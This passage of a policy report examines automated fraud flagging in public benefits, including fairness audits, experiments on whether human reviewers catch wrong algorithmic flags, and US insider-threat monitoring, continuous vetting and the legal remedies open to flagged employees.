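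The three inputs do not include origin, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents. The national statistics office gave DUO the number of students in each category with such a background. The organisation Algorithm Audit used those figures in its first audit, and its researchers later re-examined the data with software that looks for unequal treatment without ethnicity data.

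The software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which flag rates vary most. It then tests the result on the 20% of students it set aside. For 2014, it found three clusters.

| Students in cluster | Flagged as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

These figures imply that DUO flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others, assuming origin made no difference to the chance of a flag within each cluster. The researchers couldn't calculate false positive rates for the whole population, because DUO had manually checked only 3,179 students.

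The government accepted that this was indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. European law allows such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The minister apologised in 2024 and announced the compensation plan. Although the rule was simple, nobody noticed for more than ten years how its effects differed by origin.

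### Data, access and permission

The four audits depended on very different arrangements.

| | Data on groups | Access | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | City records | The city ran journalists' tests and returned totals | Ended the project |
| Rotterdam | Training data | Journalists obtained the data, code and model | Suspended the model |
| IRS | Race estimated from names and addresses | Joint research with the Treasury | Promised fewer credit audits and new selection methods |
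| Student grants | Totals from the statistics office | DUO supplied data to the auditors | Compensation plan |

Amsterdam could not legally give reporters its individual records, so it supplied the number of correct and wrong flags for eight groups at three stages, before and after the correction. Lighthouse Reports could calculate any common fairness measure from these numbers, but it had to rely on the city's calculations. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

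Totals are often safer for measuring bias than individual records with personal details removed or disguised. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one for repeat offending and one for health coverage. It found that altering records in this way can make measurements of bias badly unreliable. An agency could release such data, claim to be open and still hide a real disparity. Totals work well for questions the auditor has planned, but an auditor who later wants to examine another group, such as migrant women, has to ask the agency for more data.

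Agencies object that fairness audits require data that make discrimination easier. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality against parents shows that this risk is real. European privacy law also restricts processing data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act allows such processing where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues note that it remains unclear how the two laws interact.

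Leaving race out of the records did not protect Black taxpayers, and students were not protected by a formula that omitted their origin. Without such data, an agency also cannot show that its system treats people fairly, as Britain's benefits department found when it could test only one of nine protected characteristics. Auditors can test for fairness without giving caseworkers a list of people's ethnicities. In the American study, Treasury economists did the steps that required names, and their colleagues saw only anonymous results. The Dutch statistics office rounded its totals to the nearest ten and withheld figures for groups of fewer than ten people.

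Software that works without sensitive data is a weaker substitute. The student-grant tool grouped students by the same three facts that DUO's formula used, so it was bound to find clusters with very different flag rates. Only the official statistics established that the most heavily flagged cluster contained so many students with a non-European background. The tool is useful for finding groups to examine more closely, particularly where nobody holds data on ethnicity, but it can't establish discrimination by itself.

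## Experiments on human review of automated flags

Amsterdam planned to have three employees review a flag before a decision on someone's benefit, and Britain's benefits department says a person always makes the final decision. Researchers have begun to test whether such reviewers catch mistakes, often by giving officials or other professionals advice known to be wrong. Reviewers frequently accept the wrong advice, even when they can see evidence against it. But in the largest field trial, in an American child protection agency, workers who saw a risk score made better decisions than workers who didn't, and probably better than the software would have made alone.

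### The five links in the chain

Human review prevents a wrongful sanction only if several things are true in the same case.

| The reviewer must | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Be able to see the error | Experiments with planted errors |
| Have evidence independent of the score | Experiments that add or withhold information, and a check of where the file's contents came from |
| Have time to look | Staffing figures and time spent on each case |
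| Be free to disagree | The decision rules, and how managers treat staff who reject flags |
| Act before the harm | The dates of the review and of the stopped payment or penalty |

If each of the five conditions holds in 90% of the cases where the ones above it hold, review corrects 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the wrong flags. If an agency has flagged 4,900 innocent claimants, as in the example at the start, officials will clear about 2,900 of them and wrongly sanction the other 2,000. Review corrects even fewer wrong flags when one condition fails in most cases. Michigan's examiners had to find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered, and the state later reversed 44% of the unappealed findings that staff had helped make.

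Experiments mostly provide evidence about the first two conditions. Participants don't have a backlog or a manager who dislikes rejected flags, so they may do better than real caseworkers. They also know that no claimant will lose money, which may make them less careful. Only an agency's own records can show whether the last condition is met, because even a perfect reviewer is too late if they open the file a month after the payment stopped.

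### Errors in plain sight

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could easily work out from a list that marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest that an AI system had.

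When the original grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, and those who thought it came from AI ended up 1.59 points away. That difference is 14%, or 22% in the researchers' regression. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. A false fraud flag is a harsh error, so the teachers deferred more to AI in the direction that would hurt an innocent claimant. The label was a smaller problem than the original grade, which was three points off. Nearly half of that error remained even when teachers thought they were correcting a colleague.

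In a second experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and made some deliberately wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion.

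| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which caseworkers could answer without help. On these figures, a chatbot improves answers to easy questions only if it is right more than about 80% of the time, but it improves answers to hard questions even if it is right only 20% of the time. The 80% figure is rough because there were only four easy questions. Still, it suggests that flags with a precision of 25% could make caseworkers' decisions worse, since a caseworker with a payslip in the file can often tell without help whether a claimant declared the right wages.

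The median time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, so the suggestions didn't make people rush. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy. Caseworkers also kept overruling correct suggestions, so those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% of the hard questions right.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. DHInsights reports two experiments in which an AI system had wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors continued to believe the classification after seeing results that contradicted it. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the treatment had no effect.

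### Automation bias and selective acceptance

Someone may accept a wrong flag because they defer to the machine, or because the flag fits what they already believe about a group of people, in which case they would have accepted it from a colleague as well. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tried to separate these two explanations in three experiments in the Netherlands. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) adopts their definition of automation bias for public benefits.

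Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of whether the algorithm or the expert had made it.

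The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. This may be because the experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when officials had good reason to be alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness could fade along with memories of the scandal. The experiment can't rule out that civil servants were always less prone to this bias than other people.

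In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers tried out a realistic mock system for predicting crime, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Officers who behave like this can correct a bad system, but they can also ignore a fair one when it contradicts their prejudices.

Deference to software and selective acceptance need different remedies. If reviewers defer to software, an agency can hide from them the fact that software raised the flag. This does not address selective acceptance, for which it would make more sense to hide the claimant's name and nationality during the first reading of the file.

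### Evidence the software doesn't have

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the predictions did not on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

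A reviewer checking a fraud flag can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a flag has 25% precision, so the odds that a flagged person committed fraud are one to three, and a mismatch between two wage records is four times as common among fraudsters as among honest claimants. A reviewer who finds the mismatch in the file and treats it as new evidence will multiply the odds by four, which gives a 57% chance of fraud. But if the mismatch triggered the flag, the odds already include it and the chance is still 25%. New evidence has to come from something the software did not use, such as a phone call to the employer.

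Workers in the child protection trial contributed something that the score lacked. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams that decide which families to investigate could consult a risk score for some of the families. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and used past child welfare records to estimate the risk that a child would be taken into foster care. Teams could ignore the score, and they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

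Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in the group with the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The teams didn't simply choose the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the score, they had less need to search through the family's history and could focus more on the new allegation, which the software had not used. They also investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams without the score, with no distinguishable increase in harm, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

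The comparison with software alone is a simulation, since no agency could legally let an algorithm decide, and the trial is part of a research programme co-led by one of the tool's developers. It is still good evidence that review can work, though several conditions were favourable: the workers had their own information, about five of them discussed each case, and nothing had yet happened to the family.

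Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers should get extra help, and caseworkers who overrode it generally made worse choices. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) estimates what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm, using the fact that the booking system assigns jobseekers to them more or less at random. Among the people left to look for work alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices, which means they had withheld help from more people who needed it. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure, and those who overrode it more often also got fewer people into work.

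Caseworkers had to record a reason for some of these departures. When the reason was that someone would soon find a job anyway, their judgements were better than chance, so Rambjer concludes that they were probably pursuing other aims as well as making errors. Checking a fraud flag is a different task from predicting how long someone will be unemployed. Statistical models often make better forecasts than people do, but an official can usually find out whether a claimant worked in March.

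Two other studies suggest that an agency can't assume reviewers will use a score as its designers expect. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave employment caseworkers predictions meant to steer their effort towards people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the way intended. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores.

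### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, the best-known critic of human review as a safeguard, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The last group included the draft EU AI Act, which required human oversight of high-risk systems.

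Green's first claim is that people can't do what these policies require. Officials may follow wrong advice, as London police did when they judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Or they may overrule good advice, as many American judges did when they detained defendants whom a risk-scoring tool had recommended for release. It is also odd for an agency to adopt software because it predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to spot the software's bad predictions.

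The second, political claim is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt it with less scrutiny. The requirement also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a bad facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although the chief and the vendors had given them a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

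Green would keep humans involved, under what he calls institutional oversight. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. He would ban some uses. For the rest, whether an algorithm is justified depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If staff are to oversee it, the agency must show by experiment that they can, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency then submits its written justification to an elected body or for public comment, and can't use the system until it is approved.

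The child protection trial is the most direct evidence against the first claim, but it is also the kind of test Green asks for. It counts against his starting assumption that oversight will fail unless proven otherwise. So does evidence he cites from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a similar child welfare tool's mistakes even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

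Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban still want human oversight to be required. They argue that it improves outcomes if reviewers have time, training and real power to overturn a decision, and that benefit recipients should have a say in whether an agency adopts the software. They cite Green for the claim that oversight improves outcomes, but Green argued nearly the opposite. They also concede that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work in benefit programmes. Their better point is that agencies often buy this software to save money on staff time, and proper review uses up some of the time saved.

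Green's alternative has a weakness, because a written justification can also be a formality. The Robodebt proposal that went to Australia's Cabinet for approval didn't mention income averaging. Public review protects people only if the agency describes its system honestly or someone outside can check the description. His second claim is better supported. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, the worst faults were in rules that senior officials had set, and no caseworker could have corrected them through review.

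### Designing the reviewer's task

Ugale (2026), head of the Program Integrity Alliance, an American non-profit concerned with fraud and waste in public spending, takes a similar view in *Bias in the Loop*. He argues that relying too heavily on a risk score, or looking for familiar kinds of fraud, is a predictable result of working under pressure and not a personal failing. He therefore recommends that agencies pilot and audit how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is. His proposal resembles Green's demand for experiments but doesn't include a public vote.

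**Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a first judgment** has some experimental support. Green, who is sceptical of most fixes, cites studies in which people used algorithms better after committing to a preliminary answer. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, which is another reason to show it late. In a fraud office, though, reviewers who receive only flagged files know that each one was flagged, so the agency has to mix in unflagged files, as Britain's benefits department does with advances. Making a first judgment could also harden a prejudice, given how readily the Dutch police officers accepted advice that agreed with them.

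**Giving reasons with the flag** has had disappointing results in experiments. Explanations did not affect the police officers' trust in the advice. Green cites other experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Few organisations could supply good explanations anyway. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners and the software company SAS, only 6% felt completely confident explaining how their models make decisions.

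But a reason for a flag can either explain the model's score or state a fact about the case. A reviewer can check "Your employer reported $900 in the week of 3 March" with one call, but has nothing to check in "Housing history contributed 30% of the score". Gosciak and colleagues are now testing something like the second kind of reason by having the chatbot quote the policy it relies on. Claimants need that kind to answer an accusation, whether or not it helps the reviewer.

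**Planting known false flags** works well for measuring how often reviewers catch them, and the experiments on teachers and caseworkers used this method. An agency could do the same with invented files or old ones it has already cleared. If reviewers rejected 60 of 100 planted flags, the true rejection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show whether the safeguard works at all. Those experiments didn't test whether reviewers become more careful when they know that some flags are fake.

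Some places, including Sweden, already record how often reviewers disagree with automated flags. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses the frequency of rejections to judge whether oversight of welfare algorithms is real or nominal. A very low rejection rate is strong evidence that oversight is nominal. For example, if reviewers reject only 650 of 6,500 flags and 4,900 of the 6,500 are false, they have upheld at least 4,250 false flags.

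A high rejection rate proves much less. A perfect reviewer would reject 75% of those 6,500 flags, but a reviewer who rejected 75% at random would have the same rate while sanctioning 1,225 innocent people and clearing 1,200 fraudsters. The agency therefore has to re-examine a sample of both accepted and rejected flags. Green also suggests checking the overrides for racial disparities, which would help to reveal selective acceptance.

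**Requiring a second official for sanctions** is still mostly a proposal. The closest evidence comes from the child protection score, which improved equity more when larger teams used it, but Grimon and Mills didn't assign team size at random. If each official catches 60% of false flags, one official would miss 1,960 of 4,900 wrongly flagged people, while two working independently would miss 784. The second review would help less if that official sees the first one's signature and assumes the case has already been checked properly.

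Allegheny County required extra approval to override the score, much as Michigan's consultants had proposed, which makes it easier to accept the score. An agency worried about wrongful sanctions would instead require a second official to approve the sanction and let a single official clear the claimant.

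## Insider-threat programmes in the US government

Since 2011 every US federal agency that uses classified computer networks has had to run an insider-threat programme. The programme monitors what employees and contractors do on those networks, compares this with their personnel and security records, and passes anything suspicious to analysts. A separate system, continuous vetting, automatically checks people with security clearances against criminal, financial and other records. Spies and leakers are far rarer than people who commit benefit fraud, so even a good detector will flag mostly innocent people. An employee who wrongly loses a clearance is also less likely to get a court to review the evidence than a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit.

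### From the network to the analyst

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of government files to WikiLeaks. The order set up a task force, which wrote a national policy and minimum standards for every agency's programme. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces all three. These documents define an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorised access will harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", which covers an employee who opens a malicious email attachment as well as a spy.

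Each agency must be able to monitor user activity on all its classified networks. The policy describes software with "triggers" that detect unusual behaviour. The standards give the programme's staff access to print logs and records of unauthorised removable drives. Staff can combine this information with polygraph reports, travel records, foreign contacts, financial disclosures, payroll data and disciplinary files. If a preliminary review suggests a threat, they refer the case to a security office, counterintelligence officers, the agency's inspector general or the police.

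Suppose an analyst who normally prints ten pages prints 400 on a Sunday, which sets off an automated alert. The programme's staff check her records and find that she recently reported a trip to Turkey and took out a second mortgage. She may be selling secrets, or the printing may be for a Monday briefing, the trip to see a sister in Istanbul and the mortgage to repair a leaking roof. The software can't distinguish between these explanations, and the staff may not be able to either without asking her or her manager.

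The standards allow agencies to assess this information "manually and/or electronically", so they don't require a risk score. They require agencies to document every case, resolve it promptly and consult their civil liberties officials. Employees with clearances must sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them and use what it finds against them, and a banner on the network repeats the warning. Employees therefore know that monitoring takes place, but an analyst wouldn't learn from these notices that her printing had raised an alert.

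### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances only every five or ten years, depending on the clearance level. Employees were supposed to report any arrest in the meantime, but an unreported arrest might go undetected for years. Continuous vetting removes most of that delay through regular automated checks. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) describes two main services. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, enrols people in the Mirador system. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances across the government, runs the other service.

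Many of the alerts are data matches, in which a new record, such as an arrest record, appears to belong to someone with a clearance. An official has to confirm that the record is that person's, then decide whether the information matters. As with benefit claims, an employee can contest a mistaken match more easily than an alert about unusual behaviour, particularly if nobody will say what the behaviour was.

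### The government's reasons

A single insider can do enormous damage. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold Moscow the names of Soviet citizens working for the United States, and Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013. In 2023 investigators traced classified documents on the chat service Discord to Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard.

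The best argument for continuous vetting is the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 2013, in which Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people. Police had arrested him twice since he received the clearance, and his next reinvestigation was still years away. An automated check of arrest records could have prompted someone to review his case.

Teixeira's case supports a different remedy, which is to report and act on existing warnings. His superiors had caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but some of those who knew about his behaviour did not fully report it. His unit already had good reason to suspect him, so although more monitoring might have caught him sooner, another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

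### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The clearest calculation of how often such screening goes wrong concerns the polygraph, or lie detector. After the Department of Energy began testing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the tests could find spies. It assumed 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy's results would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee's about 90% of the time. The council thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

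| Threshold | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the first threshold the base rate is 0.1%, the detection rate 80% and the false positive rate 16%. In the formula for precision,

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.16} \approx 0.005$$

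or one spy for every 200 innocent people flagged. The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but most of the spies keep their access.

For half its flags to be correct, a test that catches eight spies could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 innocent employees, or about one in 1,250. That is 1/200 of the false positive rate in the table. Ten spies among 10,000 employees is also probably an overestimate. With one spy, the same test would flag about 1,600 innocent people and have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy.

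The council recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph, if they used the test at all, only as a reason for further investigation and never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. There is no such second test for the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph, so someone has to investigate them.

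The council accepted that polygraphs may deter spies and prompt confessions, since people who believe in the test may fear it whether or not it works. But it worried more about officials who trusted the test too much and relaxed other precautions for people who had passed. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. The Energy Department later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI, by contrast, had greatly increased its use of polygraphs and had asked some employees whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director.

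### Whether more data would help

Network monitoring could be much more accurate than a polygraph, since a record of copied files is better evidence than a racing pulse. But it checks people every working day, so it also has more chances to be wrong. If software monitors 10,000 innocent employees and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each working day, it will raise ten false alerts a day, or 2,500 a year. A small team could read ten alerts a day, but it would have to be very disciplined to give the 2,000th as much attention as the first.

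The argument for combining records is that a second source can remove most of the false alerts. If the 8 spies and 1,598 innocent people flagged at the first threshold go through a second check that flags 80% of spies and 1% of innocent people, about 6 spies and 16 innocent people remain on average. Precision rises from 0.5% to 29%, but one or two more spies are missed.

That improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. A new post may lead an employee to download unfamiliar files, work late, travel abroad and talk to foreigners. If the second check wrongly flags 20% of the innocent people the first one flagged, 320 of them remain flagged and precision is only 2%.

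MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says in *Our Approach* that collecting more data in the hope that a pattern will appear has been very costly and so far unsuccessful. It says a programme should collect only what it needs to make decisions. It also warns against building indicators around the last person caught, because patterns have to come from dozens or hundreds of cases, and even a large agency may not have that many of its own.

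MITRE currently recommends against using social media to look for insiders who may be a risk. No available technique finds the relevant posts without also flagging many more irrelevant ones, too many for analysts to sort through. An angry post about a pay freeze might be an early sign of betrayal, but thousands of loyal employees post the same thing. MITRE would reconsider if someone produced rigorous evidence that a technique worked beyond its training data and reduced the high false positive rate. It sees more value in social media once other evidence has identified a suspect, because posts may then help show intent.

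MITRE takes the same view of software that analyses the language or mood of employees' messages. It is blunter about the "Critical Pathway", a popular account of how personal problems and stress can lead someone to betray an employer. Nobody has validated this account for prediction, and MITRE says programmes can't use it to generate risk scores. MITRE publishes no error rates of its own, so outsiders can't check the experience behind its advice. The advice is consistent with the polygraph calculation, though, because a weak indicator applied to a whole workforce flags mostly loyal people.

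### What GAO found in the clearance data

GAO reported in December 2025 that 63% of the clearance data it reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete. The data were summary statistics that agencies send to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, such as the number of investigations begun in a quarter or the average time taken to decide a case, so the figure does not measure how many employees' files contain errors.

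GAO looked at 305 of these statistics, from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, and found that 118 (39%) were inaccurate and 73 (24%) were missing. It usually counted a figure as inaccurate if it didn't match the agency's own case records, however small the difference. GAO did not check whether the case records were true. The seven agencies report on more than 90% of people with clearances, but GAO did not choose them at random and covered only eight of 39 reporting requirements, so the percentages can't be applied to the whole government.

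Some of the errors were small, such as 34 cases reported instead of 38. But more than half of the inaccurate figures were off by at least 50%. The Treasury reported starting 51 Top Secret investigations of government staff, while its records showed six. DCSA miscalculated averages, which made the clearance process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024.

The figures on continuous vetting were the worst.

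| What agencies had to report | Statistics checked | Inaccurate | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to decide on an alert | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time to remove access after a confirmed alert about an imminent threat | 7 | 0 | 6 |

Only one of the 13 was usable. DCSA, which runs the main vetting system, couldn't report how quickly people lost access after the most urgent alerts because its computers didn't record it. This matters for security because a fast response is a large part of the case for continuous vetting. Employees are affected too, since nobody can say how long an innocent person typically waits for an alert to be resolved.

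None of the eight requirements GAO examined covers how many alerts turned out to be wrong, so even perfect reporting on them would not show the system's precision. GAO recommended that the director's office start checking the data properly and tell agencies how to do the same. The office neither agreed nor disagreed, but objected that it lacked the expertise to conduct audits.

### What a flagged employee can do

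The 2011 order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. An employee's main protection is an older order, Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. It applies once an agency has decided that someone should not have a clearance. The employee must then receive:

- a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits
- on request, the documents behind the decision, if the employee could get them under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act
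- a chance to reply in writing and ask for a review, with a lawyer at the employee's own expense
- a chance to appear in person before someone other than the investigators
- an appeal to a panel of at least three people, usually including two from outside the security field

On paper, the steps in the 1995 order compare well with the notices that Michigan sent to people it accused of benefit fraud. Contractors in the defence industry have somewhat more protection, because a 1960 order gives them a hearing before an administrative judge and, with exceptions, the chance to question adverse witnesses. But an agency head can withhold any step in the 1995 order by certifying that providing it would damage national security.

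The 1995 order gives employees only the documents they could get under access laws such as the Privacy Act. That Act normally lets people see government records about themselves, but it allows agencies to exempt classified records, many law enforcement files and material that would identify a confidential source. The Defense Department has claimed exemptions for its insider-threat records. An exemption can therefore keep the original alert from an employee who is trying to respond to it.

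Most of these rights come too late to prevent the first harm, because an agency can suspend someone's access as soon as it has doubts about them. If their job requires a clearance, they can no longer do it, and the agency may find them other work or suspend them without pay. Civil service law generally requires notice and a chance to reply before an unpaid suspension of more than 14 days. In *Cheney v. Department of Justice* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the notice must give enough detail for a meaningful reply, but it didn't require the agency to prove that its doubts were justified.

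In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left very little room to challenge the reasons for denying a security clearance. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking problem, then dismissed him because the job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Court held that the board could review whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had actually denied one and followed its procedures, and whether the Navy could have transferred him, but not whether the Navy was right to refuse him the clearance.

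Justice Blackmun reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one involves a prediction about future behaviour that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess. A clearance must be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so doubts count against the employee. Because there is no right to a clearance, courts seldom reach the *Mathews* factors in these cases. The dissenters objected that Congress had given employees like Egan a hearing on the merits, and that the majority had made that hearing meaningless.

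The reasoning in *Egan* applies better to the judgement of an official who has read the whole file than to an automated alert. An alert that results from mixing up two men with the same name is not an expert judgement about national security. But if an official relies on that alert when revoking a clearance, *Egan* generally prevents review of both the decision and the mistake behind it.

Courts still hear some claims. Later in 1988 the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims, though judges have since disagreed about how far that ruling helps people who lose clearances. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), an appeals court in Washington held that an employee could sue over a discriminatory report to security officials if the colleagues who made it knew it was false. A software error that nobody knew about would not meet that test.

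### Whistleblowers

Monitoring for leaks can also flag people who report wrongdoing, because an employee gathering documents for an inspector general may open unusual files and print more than they normally do. The 2011 order forbids programmes from trying to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The minimum standards require lawyers and civil liberties officials to help keep the programmes within those laws. FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013) describes the new press attention the order attracted in 2013, amid arguments about leaks and surveillance.

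Agencies may not revoke a clearance as punishment for a protected disclosure. An employee who suspects this can complain to an inspector general and may then ask an outside panel to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in May 2024 that the department had not properly offered a way to complain of retaliation to employees whose clearances had been suspended for more than a year. A suspension that long can harm an employee as much as a revocation, since few people can go a year without pay.

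### What the public is told

The White House announced the minimum standards in November 2012 without publishing the details, according to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* (2012). The full text is now available from the National Insider Threat Task Force, and privacy notices list the kinds of records that programmes hold. The public can find out roughly what agencies collect, but not which behaviour triggers an alert, how many people are flagged or how many of those flagged had done nothing wrong.

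Agencies themselves may not know how many false alarms their programmes produce. The standards require each programme to report every year on its accomplishments, resources, risks, goals and obstacles, but not on the number of false alarms. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the safeguards that apply to high-impact AI in the rest of the government.

Secrecy about what triggers an alert is easier to defend in insider-threat programmes than in benefits offices, because a foreign intelligence service has the patience and money to study a published threshold and train an agent already working inside the government to stay below it. That argument doesn't apply to error rates, which an agency could at least give to its inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees.

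### The Commerce Department's investigations unit

In 2014, the Commerce Department made its Investigations and Threat Management Service responsible for analysing insider-threat information. The small unit, set up in 2006, already investigated employees.

In July 2021 Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Senator Roger Wicker, published a report on a Commerce Department investigative unit, based on interviews with more than two dozen whistleblowers. The report called the unit "a rogue, unaccountable police force". According to The Hill's *Commerce office used racial profiling operating as ‘rogue’ police force*, the Senate staff found that agents had opened frivolous cases without evidence of wrongdoing, to exaggerate their ability to uncover threats, and had concentrated on parts of the department with many Asian American employees. The cases often led to suspended or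 revoked clearances, although later reviews mostly found no merit in the allegations. Techdirt's *Oversight Report Says Commerce Dept. Investigative Unit Went Rogue* (2021) quotes the staff's finding that the unit overclassified documents to avoid outside scrutiny.

Lawyers at the Department of Commerce interviewed 47 people and read many of the files for their own review. Their *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021) confirms much of the Senate staff's account of a unit out of control. Agents claimed broad powers to investigate crimes based on an arrangement with the US Marshals that covered little more than protecting the secretary and the department's property. They tracked cases in an incomplete spreadsheet. They requested employees' emails by phone or in person, often without recording why, so nobody could count the searches. The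 unit also made some supervisors and lawyers sign non-disclosure agreements, and they then felt unable to discuss its work with each other.

The spreadsheet listed about 1,945 open cases, and 85% to 90% of them had been inactive since before 2020. Only 54 had reached the stage the unit called an investigation. Many of the rest began with letters to the secretary, some containing no apparent threat. Agents looked up the writer in databases and left the case open. These figures help explain why Wicker's staff spoke of thousands of unauthorised investigations, while the department's lawyers thought only a small number of cases had contributed to action against employees.

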